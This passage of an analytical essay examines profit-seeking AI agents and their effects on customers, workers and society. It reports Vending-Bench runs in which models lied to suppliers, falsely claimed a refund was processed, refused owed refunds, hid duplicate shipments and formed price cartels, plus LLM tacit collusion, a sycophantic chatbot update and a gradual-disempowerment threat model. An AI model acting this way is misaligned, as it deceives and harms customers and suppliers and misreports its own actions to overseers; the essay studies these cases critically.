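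Dishonesty also doesn't always rise with success. Llama won more readers on social media while its disinformation fell by more than a quarter. Qwen's sales barely changed under the simpler training method, but its misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. Some of that increase may therefore come from the extra training itself rather than from what customers rewarded.

Using simulated customers is a weakness, and El and Zou checked one case with real people. They showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from the trained version of Llama and one from the untrained version. People preferred the trained version's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), which is very close to the simulated result. This shows that the model had learned to write pitches that appeal to people, but not that false claims made the pitches appealing or that anyone would have lost money.

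The experiment is suggestive evidence of indifference. The reward counted accuracy only where customers noticed it, so the training objective was indifferent by design. But the model misrepresented 2.6% of products, which means it was not lying whenever a lie would help. Training removed some of its honesty but left most of it intact.

Studies from 2026 give mixed evidence on how far training is to blame for deception. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compares agents that have an incentive to deceive with an honest control. Training a model towards honest outcomes made it lie less often. Training it on dialogues graded for deception made some lies more successful without clearly changing their frequency. A short run of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards as it goes, produced no statistically clear change.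 *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found strategic deception in bargaining between language models, and warns of the risk from agents that companies train and deploy to maximise financial returns.

Models can also deceive before anyone trains them to win. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents competed for contracts by submitting bids, and their deception rate was above 0.84 when the instructions didn't mention deception. Explicit permission made them deceive more without winning more. In longer exchanges, one group of models won 80% of the time with no mention of deception and 66% with permission. An operator may therefore get lies he never asked for, including some that aren't useful to him.

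### Telling a model to maximise profit

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business settings, studies what happens when the operator asks only for profit. In its simulation *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500, a vending machine in San Francisco and a simulated year to make money. The instructions make its bank balance at the end of the year the only measure of its performance. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints and refund requests. Some suppliers try to cheat it. In a competitive version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location.

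In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 set a record of $8,017.59, partly by falsely telling a customer that it had processed a refund, as *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* recounts. Radio Royal reported that the model congratulated itself for saving hundreds of dollars through "refund avoidance".

Newer models earn more, and their conduct varies widely. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026), each of the three models ran the business six times. Claude Opus 5.5 once cut the prices it had really paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged these lower prices. In another run, after its supplier refused a discount on a soda it was buying for $1.35, it told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and the competitor matched the invented price. Opus 5.5 also refused refunds to customers.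 xAI's Grok 4.7 refused most refunds and wrote into its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments that suppliers had sent by mistake.

Inc. Russia reported in July that Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, never lied directly to customers but deliberately ignored requests for refunds it owed. The table lists these findings beside the models' earnings.

| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
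|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Lied to suppliers, ignored valid refund requests, joined price cartels |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected price cartels |

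The highest earner never lied, so the simulation does not force a capable model to cheat. Other results point the opposite way. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, also from Andon Labs, reports that deceptive negotiation returned in a model released soon afterwards. A handful of runs per model is too few to establish a reliable relationship between honesty and earnings in either direction.

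Refusing a refund is also weak evidence of indifference. A $3 refund costs the business $3 and benefits the customer by $3, so an agent that gave her welfare half the weight of its own profit would refuse, as would one that gave it none. A better test would keep the refund at $3 but make the harm to the customer more serious, replacing a stale biscuit with a drink that made her ill. Lies to suppliers are even harder to interpret, because the suppliers are businesses too, and some are programmed to exploit the agent.

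The instruction is a bigger difficulty. An agent told that only its bank balance counts has been told, in effect, to set w at zero, and if it obeys, it is aligned with its operator's intent. In the competitive version the pressure is greater, because the instructions threaten the less profitable agents with shutdown, according to *Andon Labs*, an online summary of the company's work for Anthropic. One could reply that GPT-6 Astra had a profit-only instruction too and didn't lie. An employee whose boss says that only sales matter doesn't usually conclude that fraud is allowed, and a model might likewise be expected to treat honesty as understood. I think that reply is right about what we should want from a model,

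 but it doesn't tell us how the models that did lie would behave under a different instruction. Running the same year with the words "and treat everyone honestly" added would answer that directly.

Testing with real customers would remove another doubt, but it limits how far the test can go, because no researcher may knowingly leave a real person with a $1,500 bill. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven physical machines with more than 500 human users, and lists scamming customers among the behaviors the company monitors. A real kiosk can also lose money for its operator instead of its customers. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes one in the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, where Claude ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business. Poor judgement explains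 that loss better than indifference does.

### Prices that nobody agreed on

Sellers can also harm buyers without telling them anything false. In *collusion*, competing sellers keep prices above the level that competition would produce, so some buyers pay more and others go without. Collusion is *tacit* when the sellers do this without an agreement.

Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple software can learn to set prices above the competitive level. They simulated sellers that used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and keeps a running estimate of the reward from each. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts that such programs can settle on these higher prices without communicating. The programs learned to punish a rival that cut its price and then to raise prices together gradually. Programs like these have no information about buyers beyond what they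 purchase, so they are indifferent to buyers' welfare in the sense that they cannot take it into account.

Ordinary businesses can now run into this problem, because a shopkeeper can set up a language model with a paragraph of instructions. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents based on GPT-4 set prices against each other over many rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. The agents soon charged more than competitive prices, although nobody had told them to collude. Prices were higher when the instructions included a warning against harming profitability than when they included a reminder that undercutting a rival usually increases sales. A shopkeeper could include the warning without knowing that it would lead to higher prices for his customers.

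Later work has found other forms of collusion. *Institutional AI* describes profit-seeking language models that divided a market by specialising in different goods, without communicating directly. It also cites 2026 work in which online platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping assistants. Consumers lost out even though there was no agreement between any of the parties.

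In Vending-Bench Arena the models can write to each other, and several of them colluded openly. In July, Inc. Russia reported, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15, well above their $1.50 cost. When its rivals agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched the cut, and GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the management and asked it to punish Opus 5. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games and broke eleven agreements. GPT-5.6 Sol's conduct seems to conflict with Andon Labs' later statement that earlier GPT models scored well without misconduct, unless the company meant only lies to suppliers.

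Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. But it also refused refunds and invented quotes, which suggests that it had learned to avoid cartels in particular. Price-fixing is a well-known offence that gets more news coverage than a small shop's refund policy. If we looked only at prices, we would miss this pattern and conclude that the model gave buyers some weight. Buyers benefit whatever its reason for rejecting collusion, but the reason matters a great deal for predicting what it will do in situations its developers didn't think of.

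### Reading motives from transcripts

Andon Labs often quotes the text that models produce while working out what to do. In one such passage, Fable 5 describes "locking him into a dependent relationship", referring to a competitor it plans to supply. The model produced this text, like its other output, in a game about beating competitors, so it may be closer to business talk than to a sincere admission of what the model wants.

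Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This rule excludes many honest mistakes. Meeting it is enough to call a statement deceptive, but it doesn't show why the model made the statement. A model might write a false quote because it gives no weight to suppliers' interests, because negotiators in its training data bluff, or because it thinks the exercise is a game.

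The last possibility is serious because the researchers acknowledged that the models knew they were in a simulation. People who bluff at poker don't generally cheat in everyday dealings. According to Inc. Russia, Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replied that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has yet shown that current models can. He is right that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to deploy them. The same doubt applies to good behavior, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave worse when it doesn't.

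The test that holds reward fixed and varies the harm to people avoids some of this trouble, because it checks only whether the system's behavior changes with the harm. Nobody has to find out what the system feels or intends.

### Systems already in use

Evidence from deployed systems involves real people, but nobody controls the conditions, so the causes are harder to separate.

Social media feeds are the longest-running example. A company that sells advertising earns more when people stay and react, and its ranking software picks the posts most likely to make them do so. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's ranking with a feed of the newest posts and asked users what they thought of each post. The ranking amplified emotional posts and posts hostile to the other political side, which users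 said made them feel worse about that side. Users also didn't prefer the political posts it selected. Angry and delighted replies both count as engagement, so maximizing engagement doesn't require telling them apart.

This comes close to a conflict test, because the same users supplied both measures and the two diverged. But stated preferences are not the same as welfare. When Milli and colleagues simulated a feed ranked by what users said they wanted, it contained less anger and hostility but may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

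OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, is a clearer case of neglect. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI withdrew it within days. By its own account, the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another reward that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, trials with users had gone well. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks and went ahead.

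The users in those trials were pleased, but their approval was a poor test because people can reward flattery that is bad for them. The quick withdrawal is only limited evidence that OpenAI cared, since the update had drawn public ridicule and keeping it would have been bad for business too. A company's response is better evidence of whether it cares when fixing the harm costs it money.

Surveys of users would miss many harms. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) reviewed 499 publicly reported incidents by hand and recorded what went wrong and who was harmed. In most of them, the people harmed had not been using the system. Some had their faces or voices faked, for instance, and others were magazine editors who received large numbers of machine-written stories. By contrast, in an earlier study of 639 incidents involving AI of all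 kinds, the great majority harmed the person dealing directly with the system.

The finding is a reason to look beyond the customer when judging any system, but it is weaker evidence about indifference than one might expect. The most common cause, recorded 198 times, was malicious use, where a user set out to defraud or humiliate someone, so the hostility was the user's. Incident databases also favour sudden, striking events and tend to miss harms that build up slowly, as Li and colleagues warn. Li and colleagues recorded job loss only once, and ten thousand customers who each overpaid $20 for repair cover would probably never appear in such a database. Where the outcome was unclear, as when a chatbot persuaded someone to have a dog put down, they assumed the worst, so the counts include some harms that may not have happened.

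### When the indifference is the operator's

A system that acts callously may be doing what somebody chose. The appliance chain's managers could test this by keeping the agent but forbidding false claims about cover and rewarding it for sales that customers don't later regret. If the lies stop, the managers' choice of reward was the main cause. If the lies continue, the company that built the model may also be at fault.

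Either way, the managers can blame neglect only for the period before the complaints arrived, because after that they could have run the experiment in an afternoon.

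## Who gains, who loses, and whether money makes up for displacement

The appliance chain's managers have a good reply to complaints about their profit, which is that nobody has to shop there. A shopper who pays $500 for a dishwasher presumably thinks it is worth at least $500. If she would have paid $600, and the dishwasher cost the chain $450, the sale creates $150 of value. The chain keeps $50 as profit, and the shopper keeps the other $100, which economists call her *consumer surplus*. Profit is then evidence that the chain benefits people, though it understates the benefit because the shopper's $100 does not appear in the company's accounts.

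This defence doesn't require the seller to care about anyone. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that people get their dinner from the butcher and the baker because they look after their own interests, and an indifferent AI agent could serve buyers in the same way. As long as buyers know what they are getting and can go elsewhere, the agent has to offer them something they want.

### When profit is poor evidence of benefit

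When a seller deceives a buyer, profit is no longer evidence that the buyer benefited, because she pays for what she believes she is getting. Suppose an agent sells a shopper a $90 repair plan by falsely telling her that it covers the pump. She thinks the plan is worth $120, but without pump cover it is worth only $30 to her. She loses $60, yet the chain's accounts record the sale the same way as an honest one.

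Externalities such as the clerks' loss don't reduce the chain's profit either, because shoppers who get lower prices have no reason to pay extra for the sake of the dismissed staff.

*Market power*, a seller's ability to charge more than competition would allow, can raise profit while reducing the total benefit to buyers and sellers. Imagine ten households that need a spare part costing $20 to supply. One household would pay up to $100 for it, the next up to $90, and so on down to $10. If competition holds the price at $20, nine households buy the part, the sellers make no profit, and the buyers gain $360 between them. A seller without rivals could charge $60. Five households would then buy, the seller would make $200, and the buyers would gain $100, so the total benefit would fall from $360 to $300.

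### Products that people use but wish did not exist

People sometimes willingly use a product, knowing what it is, even though they wish it didn't exist. This can happen when a product makes life worse for those who don't use it. For example, someone may join a social network mainly to avoid being left out, because all her friends are on it.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured this effect for TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 students at American colleges. They first asked how much each student would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else carried on as usual. Students had a reason to be honest because real payments could depend on their answers. On average, TikTok users wanted $59 and Instagram users wanted $47. By this standard measure, 93% of TikTok users and 86% of Instagram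 users were better off with the platform.

The researchers then described a scenario in which, if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university, all the participants there would deactivate together. When users imagined the others leaving too, they wanted less money to deactivate, $40 for TikTok and $36 for Instagram, because a network is less useful with fewer people on it.

Finally, the researchers asked whether students wanted the joint deactivation to happen. On average, TikTok users would pay $28 and Instagram users $10 to have everyone deactivated, themselves included. By this measure, 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed. Students without accounts would pay even more to have the others leave, $67 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram.

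A TikTok user can want $59 to quit while others stay and also be willing to pay $28 to have everyone quit, without contradicting herself. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users why they stayed, the most common motive was fear of missing out. The company's revenue reflects only each user's own decision to stay or quit.

When the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, which people can ignore without being left out of anything, students wanted those apps to exist. This suggests that a general dislike of technology companies doesn't explain the result. Students put the likelihood of the joint deactivation at about 45%, but those who thought it more likely valued the platforms even less. A four-week break for students is very different from abolishing a platform for everyone, so the dollar amounts are less certain than the finding that the two measures can have opposite signs. Bursztyn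 and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2025.

An AI product could create a similar trap without deceiving anyone. Suppose shops reserved discounts for customers whose AI agents haggle for them. Each shopper would then have a reason to pay $5 a month for an agent, even if everyone paid less before the agents existed. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that producers can profit by making life harder for people who don't use their product. A system rewarded only for profit would have the same incentive.

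### The retailer's accounts

To judge the chain, we need to count what happens to everyone its agent affects. Economists have two common tests for this. A change is a *Pareto improvement* if at least one person gains and nobody loses. It is a *Kaldor-Hicks improvement*, named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. The second test does not require the winners to actually compensate the losers.

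Suppose the agent has the following effects in one year, during which none of the 1,200 clerks, who earned $50,000 each, finds other work.

| Party | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Operator | +$100m |
| Customers, from lower prices | +$25m |
| Customers, from misleading sales | -$35m |
| Dismissed workers | -$60m |
| Everyone together | +$30m |

This is a Kaldor-Hicks improvement because the operator could pay the full compensation of $70m ($10m to customers as a group and $60m to the workers) and still keep $30m. It is not a Pareto improvement, since the workers and some of the customers lose.

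An agent rewarded for profit gets equal credit for every dollar of the operator's $100m gain, but only $30m of that is new value. The other $70m came from other people. The chain saved $60m in wages and took $35m from customers through misleading sales, but gave up $25m by lowering prices. The new value may come from the agent ordering stock more accurately, which reduces waste.

Compensating customers as a group would also miss many of the people who lost money. Suppose the chain has a million customers who each save $25 on prices, but 100,000 of them also lose $350 each to misleading sales. Each misled customer is $325 worse off overall. To leave nobody worse off, the chain would have to find those 100,000 people and pay them $32.5m. With the workers' $60m, the bill would be $92.5m, and the operator would keep only $7.5m. The total gain would still be $30m, but the other 900,000 customers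 would have $22.5m of it.

If the chain doesn't pay, the losers can object that a clerk who can't make her rent isn't helped by someone else's ability to pay it. A defender of the Kaldor-Hicks test might reply that a society that accepts every change whose gains exceed its losses will grow richer, and that most people will gain from some changes even if they lose from others. That is plausible when losses are small and fall on different people each time, but much less so when one person loses a year's wage or when the next firm she applies to has bought the same agent.

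The test also counts a dollar the same whoever receives it. A dollar usually matters more to someone with no wage than to the owner of a chain of shops. If a dollar matters more than one and a half times as much to the clerks as to everyone else, the change lowers total welfare, because the clerks' $60m loss then outweighs the owners' and customers' $90m net gain.

Even if the chain does pay, customers can object that it lied to them, which a refund doesn't undo. A company that repays only when caught also has a reason to keep lying. The clerks can object that the job gave them more than a wage, and can ask whether the payments would continue and why nobody asked for their agreement.

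This last complaint could reverse the result. The $30m surplus is $25,000 for each of the 1,200 clerks. If losing the job harms the average clerk by more than $25,000 a year beyond her lost wage, the losses exceed the gains and the change fails even the Kaldor-Hicks test. If she is glad to have the free time, the loss is less than $60m and the surplus grows. The result depends on how many people AI displaces and how much they valued their work apart from the pay.

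### Displacement so far

AI has not caused mass unemployment in the United States. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Employment at the firms in their sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. It rose by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, whose tasks a language model could most easily take on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites two national studies, from Denmark and the United States, that found no discernible effect on overall employment.

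Young workers did worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the 40% of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. That gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reports that older workers' employment in customer service, the work closest to that of the invented clerks, stayed fairly stable or grew.

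According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, and less because they dismissed workers. This makes compensation difficult. The hypothetical chain has the names of the 1,200 clerks it dismissed and could send each of them a cheque, but it has no list of the people it would have hired in an ordinary year. A 23-year-old among them may never find out that she lost anything.

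Economists disagree about how much of the gap AI caused. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that earlier studies may have mistaken the effects of remote work for those of AI, because the two mostly affect the same jobs. Software developers rank near the top for exposure to both, and electricians rank near the bottom. Remote work could reduce junior hiring because beginners working remotely are harder to supervise and learn more slowly.

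Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they considered AI and remote work separately, high exposure to either was associated with a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025, relative to occupations with low exposure. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

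Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that their gap persists when they account for remote work, partly using data that Lambert and Schindler gave them. The two studies conflict less directly than they seem to, because Lambert and Schindler measured the junior share of new hires up to 2025, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted young people in work up to the middle of 2026. An effect that appeared mainly in the last year would be visible only in the later data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence predates ChatGPT, and that the gap is larger in their sample, which overrepresents large firms, than in national surveys. They describe the gap without claiming that AI caused it.

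The timing is another reason for doubt. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says junior hiring seems to have started falling about six months before ChatGPT's release, which suggests remote work as a cause. In his newsletter post *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, he argues that the pandemic split junior office jobs into routine tasks in a form that machines can read. If he is right, remote work began the decline and made it easier for AI to continue it.

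*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) used US administrative records and found that employment of workers in their early twenties fell by 12% over ten quarters in the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI. By contrast, Temple University (2026) reports that its economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in jobs suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI.

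*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) cites a September 2026 paper by Fairlie and Wu that found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent US college graduates. That could be true even if AI has closed off some jobs. A graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a job in a café doesn't count as unemployed, but she may have lost income and the start of a career.

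Rost and Stephany also surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms. Of those whose firms needed entry-level staff, 31.3% expected AI to reduce such hiring over the next two years, 5.5% expected an increase, and most expected no effect. The managers also expected AI to reduce hiring of experienced workers, but by less. In an experiment, managers were more willing to use AI instead of a new recruit for standardised tasks, such as recurring customer enquiries, than for tasks that required judgement. These are intentions and forecasts, but they suggest that clerks who answer routine enquiries are at greater risk than those who handle unusual complaints.

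The evidence suggests that some young people have suffered real losses, but how much AI contributed is uncertain. It doesn't show that the retailer's mass dismissal is typical of AI's effects so far. The uncertainty also complicates any plan to make operators pay, because an operator should compensate people only for losses that its system helped to cause.

### Paid work compared with cash

In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues tested whether work benefits people apart from the money. They studied 745 Rohingya refugees in a camp in Bangladesh, most of whom had little chance of finding a job. They randomly gave some of them paid work for about two months and gave others roughly the same amount in cash without work. A control group received only a small payment for taking part in surveys.

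Work raised an overall measure of psychological and social wellbeing by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with the control group, while cash alone brought no clear improvement. An effect of that size would move a typical person from the middle of the group to ahead of about 58% of it. The benefit was concentrated among men. When the researchers offered workers the chance to continue for a time without pay, 66% were willing.

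This is good evidence that a job can provide something an equal amount of cash does not. Work helped even though joblessness was normal in the camp, which counts against the common explanation that unemployment makes people miserable because they feel ashamed when everybody around them has a job.

But besides lacking jobs, people in a camp can't travel freely and have few courses, clubs or businesses to fill their time. Two months of work may have relieved a boredom that richer people could relieve in other ways. The finding that cash was a poor substitute for work in the camp may therefore not hold for people with money, freedom and other things to do.

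OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund, ran a longer experiment in a much richer country. It gave 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt and colleagues report that the larger payment reduced the share of people in the labour market by 2.0 percentage points. Compared with the $50 group, people who received $1,000 worked 1.3 to 1.4 fewer hours a week and had about $1,500 less in yearly income from other sources. They spent the largest share of the time they gained on leisure.

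In *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024), Sarah Miller and colleagues found that the money reduced stress and made food easier to afford in the first year, but these benefits faded. By the second year, the researchers could rule out even very small improvements in mental health.

Supporters of a guaranteed income can point out that people given money mostly kept working. That is reassuring for a society that still needs workers, but it doesn't show how people would fare without work. The payments were temporary and too small to live on comfortably, and most recipients had jobs or could look for one. A clerk dismissed on full pay would receive far more money but lose the work that most of these recipients still had or could look for.

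No experiment has tested a whole society without jobs. Retired people offer a partial comparison, since many of them live for decades without paid work. But they can usually look back on a career, and other people think they have earned their free time. A 23-year-old on a lifelong payment would have neither advantage. The closest practical test would be to pay everyone in a town their normal wage for several years, whether or not they worked, and then compare those who stopped working with similar people elsewhere.

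### Three accounts of what makes a life go well

Even a perfect experiment would need a measure of how well people's lives were going. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit divided theories of welfare into three broad types. On hedonistic theories, a person's welfare depends on her pleasure and suffering. On preference theories, it depends on whether she gets what she wants or, in some versions, what she would want if she were well informed. On objective-list theories, some things are good for her whether or not she enjoys or wants them, and these often include knowledge, friendship and achievement.

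Suppose a clerk called Rosa spent her days calming angry customers and getting their machines repaired. The chain dismisses her but keeps paying her full salary. After a dull first month, she settles into a pleasant routine of fishing and television and rarely thinks about the shop.

If welfare is pleasure, Rosa is probably better off and has no grounds to complain about displacement. The refugees' case would be different under this theory, because working improved their mood more than cash did.

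A preference theory has to decide which of Rosa's wishes matter. She wanted to keep her job before the dismissal, but now she would turn it down. If her earlier wish counts, the chain harmed her, but if her present one counts, it may have benefited her. Her present contentment could mean that she has found a better life, or that she has given up on one, since people often stop wanting things they can't have. A reasonable way to distinguish these is to ask what she would choose after trying life both with the job and without it. The refugees who were willing to work without pay had tried working, so their choice is evidence that working satisfied a preference of theirs.

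On an objective-list theory, Rosa may have lost something even if she never misses it, because nobody now needs her help. She could be needed again if she coached a football team or looked after her grandchildren, so the loss comes from lacking a useful role, which she could have without an employer. The weakness of this theory is that somebody has to decide what goes on the list, and Rosa could fairly ask why a philosopher's opinion of how she spends her time should outweigh her own.

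The theories also disagree about the misled customers. If a shopper buys cover for a pump that the plan excludes, and the pump never breaks, she enjoys the same peace of mind as someone with real cover. A hedonist has to say that the lie itself does her no harm, although she could have spent the money on something else she enjoyed. On a preference theory, the lie harms her even though she never knows about it, because she wanted cover and didn't get it. Someone who puts knowledge on the objective list can add that the agent left her with a false belief about her own affairs.

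Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), gives a reason to doubt the hedonist's answer. The machine can give a person any experience she likes while she floats in a tank, believing it is all real. Many people say they would refuse to plug in because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. Some of that reluctance may come from fear of change or of faulty machines. Still, it fits the common view that a customer is the victim of a fraud even if she never discovers it.

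### The case for losing work

The philosopher John Danaher thinks people are too attached to jobs. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that paid work is bad for many people and that its defects are hard for any individual to escape. Employers have great power over how their staff spend the day. Work is often insecure, and it takes up time outside working hours because people must train for it, travel to it and recover from it. A worker who refuses bad terms will often lose the job to someone who accepts them. Danaher thinks that if machines could produce what people need and everyone had an income, we should welcome the end of most jobs.

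His argument is persuasive for some of the 1,200 clerks. Most people wouldn't consider it an achievement to answer complaints from a script while a supervisor times each call. A clerk who hated the job and kept her wage after being dismissed would be better off on any of the three theories. The refugees' experience doesn't refute this, because an activity that is better than enforced idleness in a camp may still be worse than a free and comfortable life.

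But Danaher's argument supports losing jobs only if people keep an income and find something worthwhile to do, and he worries about the second condition. If machines also make the discoveries and solve the important problems, people may lose the connection between their efforts and what happens in the world. One of his answers is that they could pursue achievement in games and other activities with artificial goals. Chess takes real skill, for example, and a player can have a great career although nobody needs her to win.

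Chess might be enough for Rosa if what she valued in her old job was being good at something, but not if it was knowing that a family had a working cooker because of her.

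## Whether people would keep the economic benefit once their work is not needed

Rosa, the dismissed clerk, can go fishing all week only while the appliance chain keeps paying her. When she answered complaints, the managers had a selfish reason to pay her, because she would have left if they stopped. Now she has no work to withhold, so her income depends on their goodwill, or on a contract or law that somebody else will enforce for her.

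If only a few firms had replaced their staff, courts could deal with a broken promise in the usual way. This would be harder if AI did nearly all the work, including much of the work of courts, tax offices and police forces, because almost everyone would be in Rosa's position at once.

### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states have served human interests fairly well partly because they could not run without people. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence these systems without trying, because a system that needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them alive and reasonably cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence is easy to underrate because every society has had it.

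People influence the economy through their wages. About 60% of US GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Firms produce what people will pay for, and most people can pay because they earn wages. If AI does the work, that money no longer reaches them by default, and their wishes have less effect on what firms produce. Competition speeds up this change, because a firm that waits for human approval will be slower than a rival that lets its AI choose suppliers and investments. People also have less reason to train for jobs they expect machines to take.

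Culture has also depended on people, because an idea needs people to remember and repeat it. Ideas that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them, which loosely limited how harmful a lasting ideology could be. AI systems can now write and spread material, and they increasingly read it too, so a harmful idea might survive even if it ruined the people who held it. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models, some of which now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, and people did most of the spreading, so the example is only modest evidence that harmful ideas could survive this way.

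States have needed people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. Kulveit and colleagues think this need encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights. Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders, and crowds can protest. If AI companies pay most of the tax and machines do most of the policing, a government has less reason to educate its citizens and keep them content, and less to fear if they protest or refuse orders.

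If people could no longer earn a living from work, the state could tax AI profits and share them out. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend on the state for their income when the state no longer depended on them for revenue. Sharing the profits would protect people's income only if the state continued to act in their interest.

An AI agent that obeyed its managers perfectly would still contribute to the process by making staff unnecessary, so the argument doesn't require any AI system to deceive people or seek power. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions won't be enough.

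But societies have also protected people whose work they didn't need. Rich countries spend a great deal on people with severe disabilities and on very old people who will never work again. A defender of Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these people have children, friends and fellow voters who work, and that most taxpayers expect to grow old themselves. Pensions show that dependants can live well when other people hold economic power, but no society has tested whether they could do so if nearly everyone were a dependant.

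### Growing richer with a shrinking share

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people keep or increase their wealth in absolute terms but lose their share of economic influence. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet even basic needs in an economy that looks rich. A promise that displaced people will keep their incomes, if honoured, rules out absolute disempowerment but not relative disempowerment.

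Total output can grow faster than people's income. In a hypothetical economy, people's income starts at 100 and grows by 3% a year, while AI-directed output starts at 10 and grows by 20% a year. The AI-directed output consists of things like data centres and robot factories that people did not order and draw no income from.

| Year | People's income | AI-directed output | People's share of the total |
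|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 91% |
| 10 | 134 | 62 | 68% |
| 20 | 181 | 383 | 32% |
| 40 | 326 | 14,698 | 2% |

After 20 years, people are about 80% richer, but their share has fallen from 91% to 32%. AI-directed output overtakes their income just after year 15, and nobody's income falls at any point.

The falling share doesn't make anyone poorer by itself. Someone who cared only about what she could buy at today's prices would choose year 20 over year 0. The growth rates in the table are also made up, and the gap between them might not last, so the table isn't a forecast. If people owned the AI firms and could demand dividends, they would direct part of the 383.

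People's share of total income determines how much they can buy of anything in fixed supply. Suppose that people rent all their land, that the population stays the same, and that people and AI-directed firms each spend a tenth of their income on land. People can then rent 91% of the land at the start and 32% after 20 years. Rents have risen about fivefold while people's incomes have risen by 80%, so each person can rent just over a third as much land as before. A family that owned its plot could stay there or sell it to a data centre operator for a great deal of money.

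Kulveit and colleagues describe how relative disempowerment could become absolute. In their scenario, AI firms outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers stop making resource-intensive goods for human customers, who have become a tiny part of the market. Entertainment might still be almost free, because computation is cheap. But relative disempowerment becomes absolute only if people have to buy what the AI firms also want, or if people can no longer defend what they own.

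People can also lose political influence, even when prices stay low. Whoever directs two-thirds of an economy can spend far more on lobbying than everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence policy and public attitudes.

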